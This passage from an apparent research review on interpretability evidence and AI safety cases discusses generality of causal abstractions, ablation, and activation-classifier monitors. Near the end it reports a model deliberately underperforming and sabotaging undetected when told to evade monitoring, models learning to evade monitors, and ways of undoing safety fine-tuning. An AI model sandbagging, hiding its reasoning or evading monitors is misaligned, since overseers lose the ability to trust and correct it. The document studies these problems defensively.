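$$\text{strength}=1-\frac{\text{number of inputs assigned to the trivial model}}{\text{number of all inputs}}$$

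The combined model's faithfulness is its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength. Assigning no inputs to it gives full strength but usually more errors.

The search for a good division first tests the swaps between all pairs of inputs under each high-level model. For each model, it ranks the inputs by how well their swaps work and adds them to a set in that order, as long as the IIA within the set stays above a chosen threshold. It then assigns the largest set to the corresponding model and continues with the remaining inputs.

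They also tried this on 64 logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)". At layer 10, with an IIA threshold of 100%, single models covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination of models covered 75% and another 88%. When they lowered the threshold to 80%, every model, single or combined, covered all the inputs. These models come from two ways of solving the task: working outwards from the innermost part of the expression, or first moving the outer "not" inside with De Morgan's laws. An IIA of 80% therefore cannot show which method the network uses.

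The search for a combined model selects inputs by the same swaps that determine the score, so coverage may look better than it would on new swaps. The search also checks swaps only within each set, whereas the failures in the logic task appeared between the groups. Each additional piece also makes the explanation less compact. A combined model with a separate piece for each input would be a lookup table, so a combined model's strength means little unless the number of pieces is also given.

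### Setting a distance in advance

Buckets and combined models divide up inputs that researchers have already collected. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* instead builds a margin for new conditions into the search for a map. In this framework, an environment is a probability distribution over the outside influences on a system. An exact abstraction has to hold in one environment and a uniform abstraction in all of them. A robust abstraction has to hold in every environment within a chosen set. The method looks for the map $\tau$ that solves

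$$\min_{\tau}\ \max_{\rho\in B_\varepsilon(\hat\rho)}\ \mathbb{E}_{\iota}\big[e(\tau,\rho,\iota)\big]$$

Here $\hat\rho$ is the observed environment, $B_\varepsilon(\hat\rho)$ is the set of environments within distance $\varepsilon$ of it, $\iota$ is an intervention, and $e$ is the mismatch between the two levels. The distance is related to the Earth Mover's Distance. With $\varepsilon=0$ this is the ordinary search in one environment, and a larger $\varepsilon$ requires a stronger abstraction.

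The radius $\varepsilon$ usefully expresses the degree of generality as a single number, but P and Q could have the same radius and fail on different strings, which a profile would show. Statistical distance may also be the wrong measure of novelty for language, where writing "five" instead of "5" can make a swap fail. The method assumes linear maps and additive noise, so it does not yet cover the language models discussed here.

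### Rules that networks learn fully or in part

Training experiments can show whether networks acquire rules by degrees. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained small transformers on two tasks with one part of the rule missing. The first task uses a row of cells, each 0 or 1. A cell's next value is 1 if the cell and its two neighbours contain an odd number of ones. Three cells can form eight patterns, and Gray left the network's output for one of them unscored. The only evidence about that pattern was indirect. The network had to predict four consecutive steps, and a mistake on the pattern causes errors in later cells that were scored.

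Changing any one cell of a pattern reverses the right answer. A method that relies on similarity to the nearest known patterns therefore gets the missing one wrong, and Gray proves this for several standard methods. The transformers often got it right. After 50 passes through the training data, 8 of 80 runs recovered the missing answer. For the patterns that had failed at first, 47 of 60 runs recovered it after 220 passes. Most runs either learned the answer or failed completely, but for two of the eight patterns, some runs learned a consistent alternative rule.

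The second task uses chains of two operations on whole numbers, such as AND followed by a left shift. From four of the numbers, the network has to work out which two operations connect them. It then applies the same operations to a fifth number and writes out the steps. Seven operations make 49 ordered pairs, and the training data left out one pair at a time. Gray analysed four of the missing pairs in detail:

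- Accuracy on them ranged from 28.2% to 73.2%, averaged over three runs. It was 55.3% for AND followed by a left shift and 28.2% for a right shift followed by XOR.
- The best of the simpler methods scored between 0% and 18.2%.
- When the network did not have to write out the intermediate steps, its accuracy fell to between 6.1% and 33.3%.

Here the results varied continuously between runs. A yes-or-no verdict would put a network with 55% accuracy on an unseen combination in the same category as a method that scores 0%, although the network has clearly learned something about how operations combine. A yes-or-no verdict fits the first task better, because a network that gets only seven of the eight patterns right is running a different rule.

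### The case for a yes-or-no notion

An algorithm for addition is correct only if it works for all whole numbers, so one counterexample refutes it. The thirteen-unit network gives the right answer on a vast number of inputs, but it fails on some, such as (0, 1, 0, 200). Saying that it computes hierarchical equality "to a high degree" would not specify which inputs it gets right.

The graded view also seems to depend on the notion it is meant to replace. We need the rule to know which answers are right, so we can't measure accuracy without it. Calling an output an error also presupposes a rule. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network with one exception, where calling the exception an error means preferring the simpler algorithm to the one that fits exactly. They suggest that this preference may be justified if, for example, a larger system around the network treats the output as an error and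 tends to correct it.

The philosopher Saul Kripke (1982) raised a more radical problem in his reading of Wittgenstein. Suppose you have only ever added numbers below 57. Your past answers fit addition, but they also fit a rule that Kripke calls "quus":

$$x\ \text{quus}\ y=\begin{cases}x+y & \text{if } x,y<57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For 68 and 57, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5. Nothing in your past answers shows which rule you were following. Barman and colleagues apply this argument to language models. Training data are a finite record of use, as is any benchmark, even one with unusual inputs, so success on either does not establish that a model has learned the rule for all further cases. Success on a finite set of swaps does not establish this either, as we saw with the altered network $N^{+}$.

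One reply is that a person or model is disposed to answer in a certain way, even on sums that nobody has asked about. Barman and colleagues answer that we still cannot know whether this is a disposition to add or to "quadd". They also think that building in a bias towards the right rule is not enough, because it does not give a model a general ability to follow rules. Kripke's own solution appeals to a community that keeps correcting its members, but Barman and colleagues point out that a benchmark only compares a model's answers with a fixed record of such judgments.

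The reply from dispositions is stronger for networks than for people. A network's weights, together with the way the computer rounds numbers, determine its output on every input it can accept. There is therefore a fact about whether it will output 125 or 5, and researchers can find it by running the input. But the weights do not determine which outputs count as errors, so someone has to choose a rule for judging them.

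The argument therefore only partly supports the yes-or-no notion of generality. Addition and quus are different rules, however many answers they share. But if finite behaviour cannot establish that a network follows a rule on an unlimited domain, no behavioural test can justify answering "yes".

### Degrees within a stated domain

Someone who uses profiles can accept that addition is an exact rule. The rule sets the standard, and the degree describes how far a network meets it. A strict reading would also exclude too much. We would normally say that a pocket calculator adds, even though it can handle only a limited number of digits.

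Barman and colleagues allow for such limits. They expect a system that follows a rule to decline gradually as inputs get harder, for reasons such as memory or numerical precision, and they treat a sudden collapse as a sign that it never had the rule. In one experiment, they gave models an explicit procedure for adding numbers digit by digit and varied only the number of digits:

| Model | Accuracy at 5 digits | Accuracy at 35 digits | Expected at 35 digits if every step is equally reliable |
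|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 39% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 82% | 0% | 25% |

The last column is the five-digit accuracy raised to the seventh power, since 35 digits need seven times as many steps. Qwen's decline is close to what a constant error rate per step would produce, while Llama's is clearly steeper. However, only 24 of Qwen's 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps, so the model often reached the right answer without carrying out the procedure as written. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but the same comparison would work for them.

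The yes-or-no and graded notions are easier to reconcile if every claim names a domain. Geiger and colleagues do this when they say that the internal state of the child who fails with arrows represents sameness at best "within some limited domain". The claim that a network runs a certain algorithm on a certain domain is still true or false, but generality comes in degrees because one domain can include another. The ordering remains partial because P's domain includes longer strings, Q's includes new letters, and neither contains the other.

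For this solution to be informative, the domain needs a short description that someone can apply to a new input before running the network, such as "questions about the first three statements or the last". If researchers could instead define the domain afterwards by listing the inputs the network got right, every network would be perfect on its domain.

A claim about generality should give the size of both the domain and the mechanism, because a short description of the domain doesn't show how much the mechanism has to grow as the domain does. The domain of the ten-letter network, A to J, is easy to state, but the network would need another unit for every new letter. A network that compared any two letters in the same way could get identical results on A to J, but its mechanism would have to grow less as letters were added.

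## Which test should count most for which safety claim

A generality profile records where a network succeeds, but someone deciding whether to release a model also has to argue from that record to a conclusion about safety. Engineers call such an argument a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe it as a structured argument, one that its makers can defend, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular context. It rarely needs the claim that a network runs a general algorithm. It is more likely to need one of these:

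| Claim | Most direct test | Result that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| The model will behave in deployment as it did in testing | Generalization test on inputs like those in deployment | A failure on such inputs |
| A monitor reading an internal variable will keep working | Generalization test of the monitor | Harmful behaviour that the monitor misses |
| Removing a component removes a capability | Ablation, then attempts to bring the capability back | One attempt that works reliably |
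| No other mechanism produces the behaviour | Ablation of the known mechanism on many kinds of input | The behaviour continues without it |
| The finding will survive further training | The original test, repeated after training | A different result |

The interchange test would be the most direct test of a claim about control, such as "setting this variable changes the answer", but none of these claims is of that kind. For these claims, it helps explain a result, which can give a reason to expect the result to hold on untried inputs.

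### The ladder of causal evidence

Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability claims using a ladder that comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has three rungs, and evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Rung | Question | Evidence about refusal | What the evidence does not justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does A go together with B? | A classifier predicts refusals from a layer's state | That this layer computes refusal |
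| Intervention | Does changing A change B? | Replacing the layer's state changes how often the model refuses | That this is the mechanism of refusal |
| Counterfactual | For this input, would changing A have changed B? | On one successful jailbreak, a certain change to the state would have caused a refusal | That the same change works on other prompts |

Interchange and ablation experiments are on the middle rung, but researchers often describe them in words that suit the top one. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could interpret roughly half as stronger than the evidence supports. That figure depends on how they assigned verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to rungs. They attribute the mismatch to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

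Reaching the top rung with a neural network takes more than running the same prompt again with one component removed, because the result depends on what else stays fixed. For example, removing GPT-2's name movers did less damage when the backup heads could react than when researchers held those heads at their normal outputs. Both results answer the question "what if the name movers were missing?" This is why Joshi and colleagues want a counterfactual claim to come with a model that specifies what is held fixed.

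The ladder also ranks only causal questions, not the range of inputs that the evidence covers. A counterfactual about one prompt can be on the top rung and still provide no evidence about the next prompt. So we cannot use the ladder alone to decide whether passing an interchange test outweighs failing on new inputs. Joshi and colleagues treat transportability, which is whether an effect found under one set of conditions carries over to another, as a separate question.

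### Behaviour in deployment

For claims about how a model will behave in deployment, generalization tests should count most, because both deployment and these tests involve new inputs. If the model fails on inputs that will occur in deployment, it will fail there too, whatever the internal tests found. The ten-letter network, for example, had an IIA of 100% on familiar letters and still got (K, K) wrong. A failed interchange test is weaker evidence against a network that does well on new inputs, because the network may be solving the task with a different algorithm from the proposed one.

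A model can pass a large test and still fail often in deployment. Suppose it makes no mistakes on 3,000 independent test inputs. If its error rate were 0.1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time, so its error rate on inputs from the same source is unlikely to be above 0.1%. But if 5% of deployment inputs are of a kind the test left out, the model could get all of those wrong, and its overall error rate could be as high as about 5.1%. Testing another million inputs from the original source would hardly lower that limit.

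Developers have run into this problem, and both OpenAI and Anthropic are responding with wider generalization tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that the company first tried out internally. The model failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real use. Anthropic wants tests that follow a whole conversation.

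Wider tests help less if the model can tell a test from real use, because then no test input is quite like a deployment input. In a correction made six days after publication, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider the lack of failures together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

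Internal evidence could fill part of this gap. If researchers found a variable that represents whether the model is being tested, they could run the model on a test prompt, replace the variable's value with its value from real use, and see whether the behaviour changes. A change would be a strong reason to distrust the test results, while no change would be weaker evidence in their favour, since the researchers may have found the wrong variable. Internal evidence also helps when nobody knows the right answers on the new inputs. Huang and colleagues used it to judge which answers to trust, and Li and colleagues used it to predict which rule their 270 bracket networks would follow.

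### Monitors that read internal variables

OpenAI already uses monitors of this kind. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that starts with activation classifiers, which inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computation and examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computation as the runs it watches.

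A monitor needs only an association between the internal state and the behaviour, so the direct test is to count its misses and false alarms on new kinds of run. A monitor that misses too many cases there is inadequate even if the variable passes an interchange test. Joshi and colleagues cite classifiers built on sparse-autoencoder features that failed when the data changed. They take this as a sign that the training data had not determined which features should generalize.

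Misses by the first classifiers matter most, because the investigators seem to depend on what the classifiers pass on. In a hypothetical example, if the classifiers catch 90% of dangerous runs and the investigators recognise 99% of those, the whole system catches about 89%. Even perfect investigators would add less than one percentage point.

Ablation can help find where a monitor's misses might come from. If the behaviour continues after the variable is removed, the model can produce it by a route the monitor may not cover, so misses are likely. The monitor can still work despite this result. In the network of three redundant components, removing any one leaves the answer unchanged, yet each still distinguishes P from Q perfectly, so a monitor reading one component would work well on those inputs. But that component could later stop tracking the answer without any visible change in the network's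 behaviour.

A monitor can also work with less certainty about the variable than steering or editing requires. Joshi and colleagues compare how precisely a researcher must identify a representation for three purposes. A yes-or-no classifier works with any version of the representation that keeps the two classes linearly separable. Steering a model requires the right subspace, and editing a particular piece of knowledge requires separating the individual variables. A map that mixes two variables may therefore be good enough for a monitor but unsafe for editing.

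### Removing a capability

Ablation is the natural test of whether removing a component removes a capability. An interchange result provides little evidence about this, because the dissociation theorem shows that the effect of a swap does not limit the effect of a removal, or vice versa. But an ablation experiment measures the loss of capability only on the prompts it uses, and a safety claim must also hold for other prompts people might try.

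Suppose removing a component lowers a model's accuracy on a set of English multiple-choice questions from 90% to 25%, which is chance level with four options. If the model still gets 80% right when the same questions are in Welsh, it still has the capability, and the removal has only blocked one way of reaching it. For a claim that a capability has been removed, the generalization test should therefore count more than the large drop in English, provided that researchers run the test after removing the component.

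Changes to real models have failed in similar ways. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that edits to a model can revert when someone paraphrases the prompt. The position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) lists comparable results for safety fine-tuning, which trains a finished model to behave safely without removing anything from it. People have undone or evaded this training by asking questions in the past tense, using languages with little training data, or training the model further on harmless examples.

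Whether damage to other tasks matters depends on the safety claim. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that removing another task's circuit of heads and MLPs often harmed a task nearly as much as removing its own. A similar result for a dangerous capability would undermine the claim that the removed component is specific to that capability, but not the claim that the capability is gone, since broad damage can remove it too. Specificity matters to a developer who wants to keep the rest of the model useful.

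### Ruling out other mechanisms

The claim that no other mechanism produces a behaviour is the hardest of the five to support. One of the case studies by Joshi and colleagues shows how researchers can come to make it by accident. They patch a set of components $S$, the model's behaviour changes, and they describe $S$ as "the mechanism". The experiment has established only that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[p(y\mid \mathrm{do}(h_S:=\tilde h_S),x)\big]\neq\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[p(y\mid x)\big]$$

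The left side is the average distribution of outputs $y$ when the researcher overwrites the state of $S$ with $\tilde h_S$, and the right side is the average without the intervention. The inequality means that $S$ can change the output. To show that $S$ was necessary on a particular input $x_0$, the researcher would need

$$y_{h_S\leftarrow 0}(x_0)\neq y(x_0)$$

which means that the output would have been different without $S$. Joshi and colleagues recommend patching in both directions, as Heimersheim and Nanda do, as a practical step towards this, because it can reveal that another component takes over when the first one fails.

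To show that a mechanism is unique, a researcher has to do more than show that it is necessary. They also have to say which kinds of mechanism count as alternatives and rule them out. Whether they can do this depends on the available interventions, because two different mechanisms can look identical under every swap a researcher has tried. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up will not distinguish them, but a magnet will.

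Testing every combination of components is impractical. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, which form 620,620 different sets of three. Each set would need runs on many prompts, and a backup mechanism might involve more than three components. Passing accuracy and interchange tests cannot settle the question either, as And-Or and And-Or-And showed.

The strongest defensible claim is usually that the known mechanism accounts for the behaviour on stated inputs under stated interventions. A single case in which the behaviour survives the mechanism's removal refutes the broader claim that no other mechanism can produce it. A good safety case should therefore rely as little as possible on the known mechanism being the only one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one way to do this with several layers of protection, so that when one fails, others can prevent or limit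 harm. For example, a sandbox that keeps a model off the internet will, if it is secure, stop the model from attacking a website whichever mechanism would have produced the attack.

### Findings after further training

The results of all three tests describe a network as it is now, but further training can change any of its weights. The direct way to test whether a safety claim still holds after further training is to repeat the original experiment on the new version of the model, and that result should count for more than anything found on the old one.

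Biderman and colleagues criticize interpretability research for seldom checking whether findings hold across models and training. Most circuit studies examine one model, often at a single point in its training. When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, they usually do not know whether a larger version has it, or whether the same design would develop it if trained from a different random start. Tigges and colleagues (2024) did compare circuits across training and model sizes. They found that the high-level mechanisms were consistent, although the components that carried them out could change.

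If this holds generally, a finding about an algorithm should last longer than a finding about particular components. That would make monitors and removals less durable, because they target specific directions or components. Biderman and colleagues also note that sparse autoencoders can learn different features when they start from different random values. So a developer who retrains an autoencoder along with the model may not find the old feature again, even if the model has hardly changed.

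Ablation gives some evidence about which functions will survive further training. If the network needs a component for its training task, more training on that task will probably preserve the component's function somewhere in the network. A component like D1, whose output no other component uses, can change without affecting the loss, so a monitor that relies on it could fail after a small update. This is a reason to base monitors on variables that the network uses, even when an unused one currently gives a more accurate monitor.

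The risk is greater when training penalises whatever a monitor detects, because the model may learn to avoid detection and keep the behaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends hiding a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers) from the automated graders used in training, so that the model doesn't learn to evade monitors that read it. The same caution should apply to classifiers that read a model's internal states.

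Monitoring can also become less effective from one model to the next. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. These were adversarial tests, and OpenAI's other evaluations found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. But a monitor's results on Sol would have poorly predicted how well it works on Astra.

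Biderman and colleagues want researchers to predict such changes rather than discover them afterwards. They describe three increasingly difficult abilities: forecasting a model's properties before training ends, redirecting training that is going wrong, and designing training that reliably produces chosen properties. In memorization research, partly trained versions of a model were a better guide to what the final version would memorize than smaller, fully trained models were. A developer may likewise learn more from testing a monitor repeatedly during training than from testing it on a smaller model, but that still has to be shown.

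### Three views of which evidence comes first

Some researchers, including Li and colleagues, prioritize prediction. Biderman and colleagues also put prediction before description, but they mainly want to predict what training will produce. Their example is Charles Darwin, who in 1862 saw an orchid with a nectar spur almost 30 centimetres long and predicted that Madagascar must have a moth that could reach the nectar. Biologists found the moth more than 40 years later. Biderman and colleagues do not think prediction is enough, because a curve fitted to past training runs could forecast well without explaining anything.

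Joshi and colleagues give causal evidence the most weight. They argue against the pragmatic view of Nanda and colleagues (2025), who judge interpretability methods by their success on proxy tasks chosen to help with an ultimate goal. For Joshi and colleagues, success on a proxy is weak evidence unless it rules out internal explanations that would also produce success on the proxy but failure on the goal. This is a good objection to relying on any single benchmark, but it also applies to interchange tests, as the ten-letter network shows. Joshi and colleagues accept that extensive robustness testing partly addresses reliability in deployment, and they say that their own framework has not yet been shown to predict failures in advance.

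A third view is that the weight of each kind of evidence depends on the purpose of the explanation. Geiger and colleagues come close to this view, holding that questions about computation are best studied in connection with generalization and prediction. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare the goals, assumptions and trade-offs of six research programmes, including one that seeks a complete account of a model's mechanisms, one that judges methods on proxy tasks, and one that studies how models learn. They consider how internal and behavioural evidence can work together. They also find it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough for the failures that behavioural methods handle badly, and they list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks.

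The third view fits the five claims best, because no single test is the most direct for all of them. But it would let a researcher choose the purpose after seeing the results. Someone whose circuit fails on new inputs could say they only wanted to explain the old ones. Before running the tests, researchers should therefore state the claim, its domain and the result that would refute it.

### A Bayesian example

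The weight of conflicting evidence can also be put into numbers. Suppose a researcher considers two hypotheses equally likely: the network runs a general algorithm on a stated domain, or it runs heuristics that cover only part of that domain. The network passes an interchange test and then fails on new inputs from the domain. All the figures here are invented:

| Result | Probability with a general algorithm | Probability with heuristics | Ratio |
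|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the interchange test | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| Fails on the new inputs | 4% | 80% | 1/20 |

Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the two ratios:

$$1\times 3\times\tfrac{1}{20}=0.15,\qquad \frac{0.15}{1+0.15}\approx 0.13$$

The pass alone would raise the probability of a general algorithm from 50% to 75%, and the failure then lowers it to 13%. If the alignment map is flexible enough to fit anything, the pass is equally likely under both hypotheses, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The final odds are then 0.05, a probability of about 5%.

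The probability stays above zero after the failure because a network with a general algorithm can fail for other reasons. It can mishandle a new prompt format, or give the right answer in a form that the scoring program rejects. A researcher who rules out such causes should use a probability below 4%.

The interchange pass would cancel the failure only if a pass were 20 times as likely for a network with a general algorithm as for one with heuristics. Since no probability exceeds 100%, this requires that at most 5% of networks with heuristics would pass. With a non-linear map, every untrained Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tried could pass the test. Untrained networks differ from networks with heuristics, but this result makes a figure as low as 5% hard to defend for non-linear maps.

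Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the two results are independent once we know which hypothesis is true. That assumption may well be false. Among networks that rely on heuristics, those that pass the interchange test may be the ones whose heuristics cover the most inputs, so they may fail less often on new inputs. If 40% of them fail instead of 80%, the second ratio becomes 1/10, the odds become 0.3, and the probability rises to 23%. Before relying on this calculation, a researcher should estimate how often networks that pass one test also pass the other.

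A more basic problem with a single score is that the 13% applies to only one hypothesis, and the same results can support another. Take the claim that swapping this internal state controls the network's answer on familiar inputs. The interchange pass might be 19 times as likely if this claim is true as if it is false, while the failure on new inputs might be equally likely either way. Starting from even odds, the claim has a probability of 19/20, or 95%. Averaging this with the 13% would not be useful. A safety case should give a separate probability for each claim, along with the likelihood ratios behind it, so that readers who disagree with a ratio can change it.

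### Internal evidence in developers' safety documents

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and says the standards of aviation or nuclear power are hard to reach because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

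The Indian Express groups the guidelines under alignment training, containment and monitoring, and notes that they cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. Their measures depend on different claims. Under the guidelines, developers should set thresholds that block further progress and track whether models recognise tests, which bears on whether test results will carry over to deployment. Live monitoring depends on the monitor continuing to work. Stronger sandboxes are meant for cases where either claim is false.

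By November, OpenAI had introduced a safety-case process. It says it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. It also evaluates monitorability, meaning how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. These monitors use what the model writes and does, so good monitorability would not by itself show that a classifier reading internal states works.

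The activation classifiers do use internal evidence. They help to detect misaligned behaviour in training and, as a safeguard that OpenAI added for GPT-5.6, users who abuse a model for cyberattacks. Evidence of association, the lowest rung of the ladder, is enough for a monitor, but it would not support a claim that a model has lost a capability or has only one way of using it.

Other safety evidence comes from changing the inputs. Business Standard describes automated evaluations at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and red-teaming, in which testers try to get past a model's safeguards. These generalization tests should be the main evidence for claims about deployment, but they are weaker evidence about what a model would do if it could tell that nobody was testing it.

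A later proposal would give monitoring even more weight. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass a limit. For the first limit, OpenAI suggests criteria based mainly on monitorability, because it has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. A company would then have to argue that its monitors will work on a model more capable than any they have been tested on. Until that model exists, the evidence can come only from weaker models, so the company would also need to show how the monitors' miss rate changes as capability grows.
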